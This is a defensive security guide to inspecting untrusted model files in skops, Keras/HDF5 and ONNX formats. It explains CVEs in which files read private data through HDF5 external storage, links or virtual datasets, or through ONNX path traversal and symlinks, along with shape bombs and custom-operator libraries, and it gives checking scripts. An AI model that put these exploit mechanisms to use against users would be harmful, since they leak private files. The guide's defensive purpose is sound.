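An older shortcut, `trusted=True`, accepted everything at once. Skops's command-line tool for updating files used it internally, so people could lose the protection without choosing to (CVE-2024-37065).

Digregorio and colleagues found two cases in which the list did not match what the loader did. The first involved `MethodNode`, which fetches an attribute or method of an object. Skops checked the node's module and class, but a third field, `func`, determined what the loader fetched. The user might see only `builtins.int`, Python's integer type, while the loader followed a chain of these nodes to Python functions that run text as code. The loader never used the type the user reviewed, so the attacker could put any harmless name there.

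The other case was `OperatorFuncNode`, which is meant to call functions from Python's `operator` module. Skops combined the module and class fields into one name for the check, but the loader ignored the module field and always looked in `operator`. An attacker could put the name of a scikit-learn class in that field so the combined name looked like part of the model. The loader would still call an `operator` function, and one of those functions calls any other function it receives.

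Checking the names did not protect users in either case, because the loader used a different name from the one they had approved. Version 0.12.0 of skops fixed both flaws, CVE-2025-54413 and CVE-2025-54412. In a `MethodNode`, the module and class must now match the actual object, and the list also shows the attribute. An `OperatorFuncNode` must now name `operator` as its module.

The list is now more informative, but the user still has to recognise a dangerous name. Recipients should use version 0.13.0 or later, which also no longer switches to joblib without permission. They should refuse a file if they can't explain why the model needs each type on the list.

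### Reading a `config.json` by hand

After the zip checks, the recipient can print the configuration without loading the model:

```
unzip -p model.keras config.json | python -m json.tool
```

For a small model, it is practical to read all of it. For a larger one, this script lists every name that isn't already on a short allowlist:

```python
import json, sys, zipfile

KNOWN = {
    "keras.Sequential", "keras.DTypePolicy",
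    "keras.layers.InputLayer", "keras.layers.Dense",
    "keras.initializers.GlorotUniform", "keras.initializers.Zeros",
}

def names(value):
    if isinstance(value, list):
        for item in value:
            yield from names(item)
    elif isinstance(value, dict):
        if "class_name" in value:
            name = value["class_name"]
            if name == "function":  # the real name is in "config"
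                name = value.get("config")
            yield f"{value.get('module')}.{name}"
            if ">" in str(value.get("registered_name")):
                yield value["registered_name"]
        for item in value.values():
            yield from names(item)

with zipfile.ZipFile(sys.argv[1]) as z:
    config = json.loads(z.read("config.json"))
for name in sorted(set(names(config)) - KNOWN):
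    print("look up:", repr(name))
```

The script searches the whole file because objects can be nested several levels deep, as the initialiser is inside `Dense`. It handles functions separately because their class name is always `function`. It prints nothing for the small layer. If it prints any names for another model, the recipient should look them up in Keras's manual.

Layers that only do calculations, such as `keras.layers.Conv2D` for images, are safe to add to the list, and so are Keras's standard initialisers, optimisers and losses. Models with branching connections normally contain `keras.src.models.functional.Functional` and `__keras_tensor__` entries, which describe the data passing between layers. Other names from `keras.src` need an explanation.

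The recipient should refuse a file that contains any of the following:

- a module outside Keras, such as `os` or `subprocess`
- `Lambda`, `TorchModuleWrapper` or `TFSMLayer`, although they are built in
- an entry called `__lambda__`
- a function from a part of Keras that handles files, settings or loading, such as `keras.utils`, `keras.config` or `keras.saving`
- a custom class, which usually has a registered name of the form `package>name`

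Refusing these will also block harmless models, because many researchers write their own layers and many Lambda layers only do simple arithmetic. The recipient can ask the sender to replace a Lambda layer with built-in ones, or can read the configuration, build the same model in their own code and load only the weights. An `.h5` file keeps its configuration inside HDF5, so this script can't read it.

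If every name is acceptable, the recipient can load the file with an up-to-date version of Keras:

```python
import keras

model = keras.saving.load_model("model.keras", compile=False, safe_mode=True)
```

`compile=False` leaves out the optimiser and loss, which the model doesn't need to make predictions. The program should not register custom classes before loading the model, because a registered class takes precedence over the module and class name the recipient has checked.

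## HDF5 files: links and datasets that read other files

A `.keras` archive with a harmless `config.json` can still leak a private file, because the weights are in a separate HDF5 file, `model.weights.h5`. A dataset in an HDF5 file can name another file on the computer instead of containing its own data, and the HDF5 library then reads the numbers from that file. Old `.h5` models are HDF5 files and have the same problem.

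### A small file system in one file

An HDF5 file organises data much like a file system. Groups are like folders and datasets are like files, except that each dataset holds an array and a description of its shape, number type and storage method. Attributes are small named values attached to a group or dataset. The superblock, near the start of the file, contains the format's signature, a version number and the position of the root group.

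Each name in a group is a link. Normally this is a hard link, which gives the position of an object in the same HDF5 file. A soft link gives a path instead, like a symbolic link on a disk.

For the layer with two inputs and one output, current versions of Keras write two datasets:

```
/layers/dense/vars/0    2 by 1, float32: the two multipliers
/layers/dense/vars/1    1, float32: the bias
```

An old `.h5` model has a group called `model_weights`, with a subgroup for each layer. The configuration is JSON text in an attribute of the root group, `model_config`. It can contain Lambda layers, so it needs the same inspection as a `config.json`. The script that lists the names in a `.keras` configuration also works here if these lines replace the two that open the zip archive:

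```python
import h5py

with h5py.File(sys.argv[1], "r") as f:
    config = json.loads(f.attrs["model_config"])
```

Keras reads HDF5 through the Python library `h5py`. Old configurations often leave out the module, so the script may print names such as `None.Dense`. The recipient should look these up too.

### Three features that bring in outside data

| Feature | What the HDF5 file contains | What the library can read |
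|---|---|---|
| External link | The name of another file and a path inside it | A group or dataset in another HDF5 file |
| External storage | A list of file names, with a starting position and length for each | Bytes from any file |
| Virtual dataset | A map from parts of the array to datasets elsewhere | Datasets in other HDF5 files |

All three have good uses in science. For example, a laboratory may record each day's measurements in a separate file and use a virtual dataset to present them as one long array. A program can read the array without checking where the numbers come from, so a model loader may read someone's private files without detecting it.

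External storage is the most dangerous because it can read a file in any format, such as a text file containing passwords. External links and virtual datasets expose only other HDF5 files, such as research data or an unpublished model. A soft link can't point outside the file on its own, but its path may go through an external link. Keras doesn't need any of these features to store weights, so a recipient can reject any Keras weights file that uses them.

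### How a private file becomes part of a model

Suppose an attacker publishes a model in which one dataset has the right shape but uses external storage that points to a file found on many computers. When the recipient loads the model, the HDF5 library opens that file with the recipient's permissions, and Keras copies its bytes into a tensor as if they were weights. The model can load without an error because any four bytes form a valid float32 value.

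For example, the password file on a Linux computer usually begins with "root". Keras would interpret those four letters as a single weight of about 7.59 × 10³¹. A number that large looks wrong to anyone who prints the weights, but few people do. The conversion loses no information, so anyone who sees the number can turn it back into the four letters.

The attacker still needs to obtain the weights, and one of the two main ways is to read them from the model's output. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias, so if all inputs are zero and nothing further changes the result, the output equals the bias. In the demonstration in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2546* (2026), a layer with 32 outputs revealed up to 128 bytes of a local file this way. An online service that loads users' models and returns predictions would give the attacker that output directly.

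The other way is through a new copy of the model. When the recipient saves the model again, Keras replaces the reference to the private file with the bytes it read from that file, stored as ordinary weights. If the recipient then publishes the new file, perhaps after adapting the model to a new task, the attacker can download it. Someone who loads the model on a private computer and never shares the results is in much less danger.

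OSV also reports that `/etc/passwd`, a text file, was leaked through an external link. This is hard to reconcile with the format, because HDF5 can follow an external link only into another HDF5 file. The report's log shows the program opening `/etc/passwd`, but that doesn't establish a leak, because the library has to open the file to look for the HDF5 signature. The demonstration that uses external storage doesn't have this problem.

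In July 2026, an attacker uploaded valid HDF5 files to Hugging Face's dataset service, with paths on the server listed as external storage. *HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) describes how the service read its own source code and `/proc/self/environ`, which holds a running program's settings and often its passwords, and returned the contents as rows of a dataset. This part of the attack ran no code; the attacker used a separate flaw for that. The files were datasets, but model files can use external storage in the same way.

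The HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, does not regard this as a vulnerability in HDF5. Its *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* points out that external storage has been a documented feature since version 1.0.0, and calls the incident a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The organisation has an interest in that conclusion, but in practice it means that upgrading the HDF5 library does not stop the leak. The program that opens the file, which for models is Keras, has to refuse these features.

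### Three rounds of fixes in Keras

The person who reported the problem to Keras's developers first confirmed it in October 2025, and it became public in February 2026 as CVE-2026-1669. `safe_mode` did not prevent it, because that setting applies to the objects that Keras builds from the configuration, not to the weights. Keras 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 added checks for external storage and external links.

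These checks did not cover virtual datasets. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), the code never checked `is_virtual`, the `h5py` property that identifies them. The original report recommended checks for external storage and links but didn't mention virtual datasets either. Versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 extended the checks to virtual datasets. According to NewReleases, version 3.12.2 also applied all the HDF5 checks to old `.h5` files.

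The third flaw, CVE-2026-9335, arose because `keras.saving.load_weights` and `KerasFileEditor`, a tool for examining and changing weight files, bypassed Keras's helper functions for opening groups and datasets safely. Miggo's *CVE-2026-9335* explains that both used ordinary expressions such as `f["model_weights"]`, and `h5py` follows links by default when it evaluates these. The flaw is particularly unfortunate in the file editor, since a cautious user might open a suspicious file there first.

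| CVE | What Keras still followed | Made public | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1669 | External storage and external links | February 2026 | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12480 | Virtual datasets | July 2026 | 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-9335 | Links, in `load_weights` and `KerasFileEditor` | August 2026 | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

Users therefore need version 3.15.0 or later, or 3.12.3 if they have to stay on the 3.12 series. NVD's *CVE-2026-9335 Detail* (2026) lists versions up to 3.14.0 as affected, which suggests that 3.14.1 is safe, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3633* (2026) lists 3.14.1 as affected too. It is safer to go by OSV's list.

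The record for the first flaw starts at Keras 3.0.0, but the finder first demonstrated the leak with TensorFlow 2.12.0, which uses Keras 2. OSV's list for the third flaw also includes all earlier Keras versions, and the only fixes are in Keras 3. Anyone who has to use Keras 2 should not load HDF5 files from strangers with it.

The same mistake could easily happen again. The normal way of reading an HDF5 file follows links, so developers have to remember to use the safe helper functions every time they write code that reads one. Heber and Pourmal report that `h5py` had no direct way to forbid outside files altogether. The `h5py` maintainers have asked the HDF Group for a single control that covers links, external storage and virtual datasets, but this was still a proposal in August 2026. The recipient should therefore inspect the file separately, even with a current version of Keras.

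### Filters that load plug-ins

HDF5 can pass an array through filters before storing it, for example to compress it. The dataset's description records each filter's ID number, and the HDF5 library applies the filters in reverse when it reads the data. A few common filters are built into the library. For others, it searches certain folders for a plug-in, a code library that runs inside the program reading the file.

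The model file contains only the filter's number, not the plug-in, so to run code this way an attacker also has to get a malicious plug-in into one of the folders that HDF5 searches. TensorFlow 2.17.0 looked for plug-ins in an unsecured location (CVE-2026-2492). Someone with a limited account on the same computer could put a plug-in there, and it would run with the permissions of whoever used TensorFlow. TensorFlow's developers responded by disabling HDF5 plug-ins. An attacker who can only send a file can't exploit this flaw, so the danger is mainly on shared computers.

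Keras doesn't use filters when it saves weights, so recipients can turn plug-ins off without losing anything. According to Heber and Pourmal, they can do this by setting the environment variable `HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD` to `::`. The HDF Group has also developed digital signatures for plug-ins, which Song, Breitenfeld and Byna present in *Securing HDF5 Plugins with Digital Signatures*. Signature checks require HDF5 2.2.0 or later, and whoever builds the library has to enable them and supply a list of trusted keys.

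### Bytes in front of the file

The user block is optional data before an HDF5 file's signature. The HDF5 library skips it, but another program may read it, for instance as a script or a pickle.

Heber and Pourmal discuss the user block as a privacy problem. They advise anyone who removes sensitive information from an HDF5 file to search its raw bytes too, including the user block and unused space, because data that HDF5's tools no longer show may still be in the file. The same applies to a recipient looking for hidden data, because listing the datasets doesn't show everything in the file.

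### Memory errors in the HDF5 library

The HDF5 library is written in C and has a long history of memory errors. HDF Group's *New HDF5 CVE issues fixed in 1.14.4* (2024) lists more than 20 CVEs that researchers found by fuzzing (automatically altering files and watching for crashes). Most such flaws receive a medium severity rating. According to the announcement, no known CVEs remained in version 1.14.4, but researchers reported many more in 2025, including some that let a file make the library write outside its allocated memory.

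Heber and Pourmal reviewed this history and found that, in most cases, the library had used a size, count or position from the file without first checking it. They consider it credible that some of these flaws could let an attacker take over the program, though others only crash it.

Some of the library's checks are also written as assertions, which the compiler leaves out of release versions. A public issue estimates that 50 to 100 checks on values from the file may be affected. Nobody has confirmed that number, and some of these checks may duplicate others that remain active. In one tested case, on a development version of HDF5 2.3.0, a file that declared a record size of zero made the program divide by zero and crash.

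For most of the CVEs in their table, Heber and Pourmal could not establish which versions are affected or fixed. A recipient therefore can't pick a version known to be free of these flaws, and the best option is the newest one. `h5py` often comes with its own copy of the library, so upgrading HDF5 elsewhere on the computer may not change the copy that Keras uses. This command prints the version in use:

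```
python -c "import h5py; print(h5py.version.hdf5_version)"
```

Inspection tools can also have memory errors. A malicious file can trigger one in `h5dump`, the HDF Group's program for printing a file's contents, in version 1.14.1-2 and earlier (CVE-2026-34734). The advisory confirms a crash but not whether an attacker could run code. These versions are therefore a poor choice for a first look at an untrusted file.

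### Inspecting the file

The following Python script checks each group and dataset in turn and stops at the first thing that an ordinary weights file shouldn't contain. It reads only each dataset's description, not its contents, so it does not open the files that a malicious dataset names.

```python
import os, sys
import h5py

def need(ok, problem, where=""):
    if not ok:
        sys.exit(f"refuse: {problem} {where!r}")

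seen = set()

def walk(group, path=""):
    total = 0
    for name in group:
        where = f"{path}/{name}"
        link = group.get(name, getlink=True)  # does not follow the link
        need(isinstance(link, h5py.HardLink), "soft or external link", where)
        item = group[name]
        need(item not in seen, "object with two names", where)
        seen.add(item)
        if isinstance(item, h5py.Group):
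            total += walk(item, where)
            continue
        need(isinstance(item, h5py.Dataset), "unexpected object", where)
        need(not item.is_virtual, "virtual dataset", where)
        need(not item.external, "external storage", where)
        filters = item.id.get_create_plist().get_nfilters()
        need(filters == 0, "filter", where)
        need(item.dtype.kind in "biuf", "unexpected type", where)
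        size = item.size * item.dtype.itemsize
        need(item.id.get_storage_size() == size, "wrong size", where)
        print(size, item.shape, repr(where))
        total += size
    return total

with h5py.File(sys.argv[1], "r") as f:
    need(f.userblock_size == 0, "user block")
    need(walk(f) <= os.path.getsize(sys.argv[1]), "total size")
```

For a `.keras` archive that has passed the zip checks, the recipient first copies the weights out and then runs the script, here saved as `check_h5.py`, with plug-ins turned off:

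```
unzip -p model.keras model.weights.h5 > weights.h5
HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD=:: python check_h5.py weights.h5
```

The script must check a link's type before it evaluates `group[name]`, since that expression would follow an external link. It also checks for virtual datasets before reading the shape, because HDF5 may have to open the other files to work out how large some virtual datasets are.

HDF5 lets a group contain a hard link to one of its own parent groups, and a script that followed such a link could loop forever. The check for objects with two names prevents this. The only permitted types are true-or-false values, integers and floating-point numbers, because ordinary weights don't contain text or references to other objects.

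The script then compares each dataset's shape with the space it takes up in the file. A float32 array of 512 by 256 needs

512 × 256 × 4 = 524,288 bytes,

and since Keras doesn't compress weights, the file must set aside exactly that amount. A dataset with less space than its shape requires may be a "shape bomb". HDF5 doesn't have to store numbers that nobody has written, so a tiny file can declare a gigantic array, and a program that reserves memory for the whole array then crashes. Corgea's *Keras vulnerable to DoS via Malicious .keras Model* describes a 31 KB model that made Keras request 8.88 PiB, or about ten million gigabytes (CVE-2026-0897). The last line of the script also makes sure that the datasets together are no larger than the file.

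As with the zip script, any error counts as a refusal. Some harmless files will fail, such as those with compressed weights. The recipient can ask for an uncompressed copy, or for the same weights in safetensors or `.npz`, neither of which can refer to other files.

The script reads files through `h5py` and the HDF5 library, so a file that exploits a memory error in the library could compromise the computer during the inspection. For a file from a stranger, it is best to run the script under an account or in a container without access to private files or the network. Loading the model there too gives some protection if both Keras and the script miss a way to read outside data, because the library can open only files that the account can read.

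## ONNX files: external data, custom operators and the loader's checks

Large ONNX models normally keep their weights in separate files and refer to them by path, so a recipient can't refuse every reference to another file, as they can with Keras. The loader has to follow some paths and refuse others. However, an ONNX graph can't contain or import Python code.

### The graph inside the message

An ONNX file is a Protobuf message with other messages nested inside it. The outermost message, the model, holds the graph, which holds nodes and weights. As onnx-light's *Protobuf format applied to ONNX* explains, each nested message starts with its length, so a program can find the end of a tensor without interpreting the numbers in it.

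The `onnx` package can print a model in a readable syntax. The layer with two inputs and one output looks like this:

```
<ir_version: 10, opset_import: ["" : 21]>
layer (float[N, 2] x) => (float[N, 1] y)
<
  float[2, 1] W = {0.6533, 0.3413},
  float[1] b = {-0.1112}
>
{
  product = MatMul(x, W)
  y = Add(product, b)
}
```

The second line declares the input `x` and the output `y`, where `N` is the number of examples the model processes at once. `W` and `b` are initialisers, ONNX's name for stored weights. The last block contains the two nodes.

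The first line gives the versions of the file format and the operator set, a published list of operators with fixed meanings. A domain and a version number identify each set, and the empty domain stands for ONNX's standard operators. According to ONNX's specification, a model must name every set it uses, and a runtime that doesn't support all the operators in a set must reject the model.

A node contains the name and domain of an operator, its inputs and outputs, and attributes, which are constants such as numbers, text, tensors or a nested graph for a loop. A standard node can't hold a Python function or make the runtime import one. If an ONNX runtime has no implementation of an operator, it stops with an error, whereas Keras used to import one.

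An ONNX file can define new operators as model-local functions. The body of a function is another list of nodes, so a function can do only what the operators in it can do. But an inspection that reads only the main graph will miss nodes inside functions and nested graphs. The specification also lets a runtime replace a function's body with its own implementation of the same name, so the nodes in the file may not be the ones that run.

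### Weights in separate files

Protobuf does not support files larger than 2 GB, and language models usually exceed that limit. As onnx-extended's *External Data and Big Models* describes, ONNX gets around it by saving the weights outside the main file. An example in mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* includes this tensor of 1,024 numbers:

```
float[1024] B1 = [
  "location": "weights.bin", "offset": "303104", "length": "4096"
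]
```

The loader opens `weights.bin`, skips the first 303,104 bytes and reads the next 4,096, the correct length for 1,024 four-byte numbers. Only the file's location is required; the offset and length are optional. ONNX's *External Data* also allows a SHA-1 checksum of the weights file, but ONNX's loader never compares it with the file. The recipient's own SHA-256 record of the whole folder gives better protection.

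The location of an external data file is relative to the folder that contains the model. If the model is in `/home/ana/translator`, then `weights.bin` refers to `/home/ana/translator/weights.bin`, and `../notes.txt` refers to `/home/ana/notes.txt`, which is outside the folder. If the loader follows the second path, it reads Ana's notes as weights. As with HDF5, the attacker still has to obtain those weights through the model's output or a new copy of the model.

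ONNX's developers have had to fix this several times. At first, versions before 1.13.0 accepted paths starting with `../` (OSV, *CVE-2022-25882*, 2023). A later fix removed the dangerous characters only from the start of the path. HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024) lists versions up to 1.15.0 as affected and demonstrates the flaw with the location `external_data/../../secret`, which enters a subfolder and then goes up twice.

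By 2026 the loader rejected absolute paths and any remaining `..`, joined the location to the model's folder and checked that the result was a regular file. But that last check followed symbolic links. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) explains that if `tensor.bin` in the model's folder is a link to a regular file elsewhere, the check passes and the loader reads that file.

OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) describes essentially the same weakness but rates it 8.7 out of 10, while GitLab rates it 5.5. The higher score assumes an attack over a network with no action by the victim, which fits a service that loads uploaded models automatically. The lower score is more realistic for someone who downloads a model and opens it. The link also has to reach the victim's disk, and GitHub's *GHSA-3r9x-f23j-gc73* describes the likely route, a compressed archive that contains both the model and the link.

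The third problem, CVE-2026-34446, involved hard links. The code didn't check whether a file had more than one name, so a second name for a private file passed as an ordinary weights file. OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* warns that a single malicious model on a hub would be enough to steal secrets. That seems exaggerated, because a model file can't create a hard link on the recipient's disk. The link has to be created some other way, such as by unpacking a tar archive or by another user of the same computer. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of only 4.7 and rates the attack as complex.

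Version 1.21.0 fixed all three, along with two related flaws:

- The loader copied every key in a tensor's external data onto a Python object without checking the names, so a model could overwrite the object's internal properties (Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34445* (2026)).
- When saving a model, ONNX followed symbolic links too. An attacker who could write to the output folder could make the victim append data to another file, such as the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer (Debian's *CVE-2026-49114*).

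Debian's packages, including 1.20.0 in its development release, still had the second flaw when Debian published that page. Users should check their version with `python -c "import onnx; print(onnx.__version__)"`. ONNX's *API Reference* already shows version 1.23.0.

### The four checks

ONNX's *External Data Security* describes the protection that replaced the old test. It consists of four checks, and different functions use different ones:

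| Check | What ONNX does | Loading | Saving | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path containment | Resolves `..` and links in every part of the path, then requires the result to be inside the model's folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link refusal | Rejects the file if it is itself a symbolic link | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opening without following links | Tells the operating system to refuse links as it opens the file | Yes | Yes | No |
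| Hard-link count | Rejects a file with more than one name | Yes | No | Yes |

The third check guards against another program replacing `weights.bin` with a link after the loader has examined it but before the loader opens it. Since version 5.6, the Linux kernel can check the path and open the file in a single step, which leaves no time for the replacement. On systems without this feature, ONNX compares the file it has opened with the intended one.

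Saving skips two of the checks because the output file may not exist yet, and the model checker skips the third because it doesn't open the weights. The developers don't run their link tests on Windows, so there is less evidence that the protection works there. On computers that ignore case in file names, ONNX may reject a legitimate path, but this doesn't let a malicious one through.

ONNX now also accepts only five known keys for external data, requires offsets and lengths to be non-negative, and compares them with the file's actual size. Previously, a negative length made the loader read to the end of the file, and a length of several petabytes could exhaust memory even if the weights file was tiny.

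### Other loaders have their own rules

Upgrading the `onnx` package protects only programs that use it to read the weights. The onnx-ir library, which is for inspecting and transforming models, has its own code for external data. According to ONNX's security notes for onnx-ir, it allows a symbolic link if the target is inside the model's folder, so that several names can share one weights file. This is reasonable because such a link exposes only files that the model could refer to directly.

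A more serious difference is that onnx-ir skips every check when `base_dir`, the folder the paths start from, is empty, as it is by default. The developers chose this behavior for programmers who construct tensors in their own code. Anyone who opens a stranger's model with onnx-ir has to set `base_dir` to the model's folder. Even then, a program could swap the file after onnx-ir checks it and before onnx-ir opens it, a gap the developers plan to close.

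Most people run ONNX models with ONNX Runtime, a separate program from Microsoft. yuslepukhin's *Address security issue of loading arbitrary files as external data* (2025) added a path check to it in December 2025. After the release, users complained that models in Hugging Face's cache no longer loaded. The cache's `snapshots` folder contains symbolic links to files in a neighbouring folder, `blobs`, and the new check rejected these links because they led outside the model's folder. The developer replied that reverting the change was "not an option".

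tianleiwu's *Enable Robust Symlink Support for External Data (HF Cache Support)* (2026) solved this by adding a second check to ONNX Runtime. If the weights are not inside the folder from which the user loaded the model, ONNX Runtime now checks whether they are in the folder where the model file is actually stored. In the cache, both files are in `blobs`, so the model loads. The `onnx` package still rejects these symlinks. Downloading with `--local-dir` avoids the problem in both programs because it produces ordinary files.

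A program can also read an ONNX file into memory and pass the bytes to ONNX Runtime, without specifying which folder the model came from. Until 24 February 2026, external data paths containing `..` could get through when a model was loaded this way. *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes* (adrianlizarraga, 2026) then added a search for two consecutive dots, which also rejects harmless names like `weights..bin`. Another developer correctly doubted that this would stop symbolic links. According to the description of a later change, *Cleanup external data path validation*, ONNX Runtime had checked only the text of the path and now resolves links as well. Version 1.25.0 includes this later change.

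In May 2026, the developers found that sparse tensors, which store only the non-zero numbers, bypassed the path check. ONNX Runtime's *Validate sparse tensor external file paths* fixes this but defers fixing a related flaw that lets a sparse tensor refer to a position in the program's memory instead of a file.

Reading an ONNX model into memory once and hashing those bytes works well only if the whole model is in a single file. If the weights are stored separately, the hash of the main file doesn't cover them, and it is better to load the model by its path from a private folder.

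### Custom operators need code from elsewhere

A node may use an operator outside the standard sets, such as `Tokenize` in the domain `com.example`. The ONNX file contains only the operator's name and the node's settings. ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* explains that the implementation is usually in a shared library (a `.dll` file on Windows or a `.so` file on Linux), which the user's program registers before loading the model.

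Registering a custom operator library runs its code with the user's permissions, before ONNX Runtime reads any of the model's nodes. An attacker can therefore publish an ONNX file that passes every inspection, with instructions to install a malicious library first. The request seems natural because the model won't load without the library. The recipient should judge the library as they would any other program from that source, and should never register one just because it came with the model. It is safer to ask for a version of the model that uses only standard operators.

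ONNX Runtime has some nonstandard operators built in, many of them in the domain `com.microsoft`, and these need no extra library. Their presence in a model is normal, but the recipient should still look up each name.

ONNX Runtime once had an operator, `PyOp`, whose nodes named a Python module and class, and the runtime called a method of that class. Users had to build ONNX Runtime themselves with a special option and put the module where Python could find it, so a model file alone could not make the operator work. ONNX Runtime's *How to use the Python Operator (PyOp)* now marks it as deprecated and unsupported, and warns that "all security or other risks should be considered beforehand". Its replacement, described in ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions*, uses functions that the recipient's own program defines and registers. A model that contains `PyOp` is either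 very old or suspicious, and there is no good reason to load it.

Custom operators can also hide most of a model from inspection. In an example from ONNX Runtime's manual, a single node called `OpenVINO_Wrapper` contains a complete model in the format of OpenVINO, another program for running models. A list of the ONNX nodes shows only this operator, not the calculation inside it.

The built-in `EPContext` operator is similarly hard to check. Converting a large model for a specialised AI chip can take tens of minutes, so the chip maker's software can save the compiled result using an `EPContext` node. According to ONNX Runtime's *OnnxRuntime EP Context Cache Feature Design*, the node either contains the compiled data or gives the relative path of a separate file that contains it. The chip maker's software loads this data directly. The document says the software should detect incompatible versions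 and failed loads, but a recipient has no practical way to read the compiled data and see what it does.

The path to the compiled file is an attribute of the `EPContext` node, so a search through the tensors' external data won't find it. ONNX Runtime's developers treat these file names as untrusted. If a model from a stranger contains `EPContext` nodes, it is best to refuse it and ask for the original ONNX model, which the recipient can compile on their own machine by setting `ep.context_enable` to 1.

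### What ONNX takes responsibility for

In its security assurance case, ONNX (2026) sets out which dangers the project tries to prevent. The current version, from August 2026, covers the `onnx` package:

| Situation | In scope |
|---|---|
| A malformed file corrupts memory during parsing, checking, shape inference or version conversion | Yes |
| An external data path leads outside the model's folder | Yes |
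| One of these tools uses up the computer's memory or time | No |
| The reference runtime, a simple Python implementation of the operators, runs an untrusted model | No |
| A model reads a file that the user has put in its folder | No |

(Shape inference works out the size of each intermediate result without running the model.)

The last row means that a model saved in someone's Downloads or home folder can refer to any file in that folder or its subfolders and still pass all four path checks. Each model should therefore have its own folder.

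Memory safety is a goal for the package, but the evidence for it is still limited. The same document describes fuzzing of the package as at an "early stage". It also states that loading a model doesn't run the model checker, and that the checker works on a best-effort basis, so a model that passes may still break ONNX's own rules. For example, *ONNX check_model Consistency Gaps*, a 2026 validation report, found that the checker in version 1.21.0 accepts tensors whose stored data is shorter or longer than their declared shape requires, and that a very large shape can make the checker's multiplication overflow.

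ONNX's February 2026 draft explicitly excludes ONNX Runtime and other inference engines because they are separate projects. ONNX's security policy makes users responsible for establishing where a model came from and isolating it when they run it. A successful `onnx.load` doesn't show that another program will handle the model safely.

### Inspecting the file

The order of the inspection matters because `onnx.load` reads external data by default. The recipient should:

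1. parse the file without its external data
2. list every operator outside the standard domains
3. resolve every external path and refuse links
4. compare each tensor's shape with the space set aside for it
5. run the model checker

This script follows that order, except that it checks the path and size of each tensor together:

```python
import math, os, sys
import onnx
from onnx import NodeProto, TensorProto

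STANDARD = {"", "ai.onnx", "ai.onnx.ml"}
KEYS = {"location", "offset", "length", "checksum"}
WIDTH = {"FLOAT": 4, "DOUBLE": 8, "FLOAT16": 2, "BFLOAT16": 2,
         "INT8": 1, "UINT8": 1, "INT32": 4, "INT64": 8, "BOOL": 1}

def need(ok, problem, where=""):
    if not ok:
        sys.exit(f"refuse: {problem} {where!r}")

def parts(message):  # the message and everything nested in it
    yield message
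    for field, value in message.ListFields():
        if field.message_type:
            single = hasattr(value, "ListFields")
            for item in [value] if single else value:
                yield from parts(item)

path = sys.argv[1]
folder = os.path.realpath(os.path.dirname(path))
model = onnx.load(path, load_external_data=False)

operators = {(p.domain, p.op_type) for p in parts(model)
             if isinstance(p, NodeProto)}
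for domain, name in sorted(operators):
    if domain not in STANDARD:
        print("look up:", repr(domain), repr(name))

for t in parts(model):
    if not isinstance(t, TensorProto):
        continue
    external = t.external_data or t.data_location == TensorProto.EXTERNAL
    if not external and not t.HasField("raw_data"):
        continue
    need(min(t.dims, default=0) >= 0, "negative shape", t.name)
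    size = math.prod(t.dims) * WIDTH[TensorProto.DataType.Name(t.data_type)]
    if not external:
        need(len(t.raw_data) == size, "wrong size", t.name)
        continue
    info = {e.key: e.value for e in t.external_data}
    need(len(info) == len(t.external_data), "repeated key", t.name)
    need(set(info) <= KEYS, "unknown key", t.name)
    file = os.path.join(folder, info["location"])
    need(os.path.realpath(file) == file, "link or indirect path", file)
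    need(file.startswith(os.path.join(folder, "")), "outside folder", file)
    need(os.path.isfile(file), "not a regular file", file)
    status = os.stat(file)
    need(status.st_nlink == 1, "hard link", file)
    start = int(info.get("offset", 0))
    length = int(info.get("length", status.st_size - start))
    need(length == size, "wrong size", t.name)
    need(0 <= start <= status.st_size - length, "outside file", t.name)
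    print(size, repr(info["location"]), repr(t.name))

onnx.checker.check_model(path)
```

The function `parts` visits every message in the file, including function bodies, nested graphs and sparse tensors. ONNX's helper for listing tensors leaves out sparse ones, so a script that relied on it could miss an external path. Python integers can't overflow, which avoids the checker's problem with very large shapes.

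Since ONNX doesn't promise to limit memory or time, the recipient should do so. On Linux, this command allows the script about 8 GB of memory and five minutes:

```
(ulimit -v 8000000; timeout 300 python check_onnx.py translator/model.onnx)
```

As before, any error counts as a refusal. The table of number widths leaves out rarer types, such as the 4-bit numbers in some compressed models. The user can add these after looking up how ONNX stores them.

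The script passes the checker a file path instead of a loaded model because the checker can't handle loaded models over 2 GB. The recipient should look up each operator the script prints in ONNX Runtime's documentation or among the functions in the file, and refuse the model if any operator is in neither. If the script prints no operators, the model needs no outside code, but standard operators could still be combined to produce harmful behaviour.

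## Harmful behaviour built from ordinary graph operators

A graph can pass all the checks described so far and still do harm, because those checks don't cover what its operators do together. In TensorFlow, some standard operators can read files or use the network. ONNX's standard operators only calculate, but an attacker can arrange them so that the model gives a wrong answer whenever a secret signal appears in the input.

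### SavedModel operators that reach files and the network

Many TensorFlow operators use the disk for legitimate reasons. A text model may read its vocabulary from the `assets` folder, and SavedModels normally contain operators that save and restore the weights. But whoever makes the graph chooses the paths these operators use.

`ReadFile` and `WriteFile` are easy to recognise, and scanners look for them. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, searched the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for less obvious operators. They used an agent, a language model that works in steps and calls other tools. It picked out functions that TensorFlow can store in a SavedModel and judged whether each could read files, write files, or send or receive data. The researchers then checked the results by hand. Their examples include these:

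| Operator | Normal use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` | Reads training data | Reads a private file |
| `InitializeTableFromTextFile` | Loads a vocabulary or similar table | Reads a private text file |
| `SaveSlices` | Saves tensors | Writes to a file of the attacker's choice |
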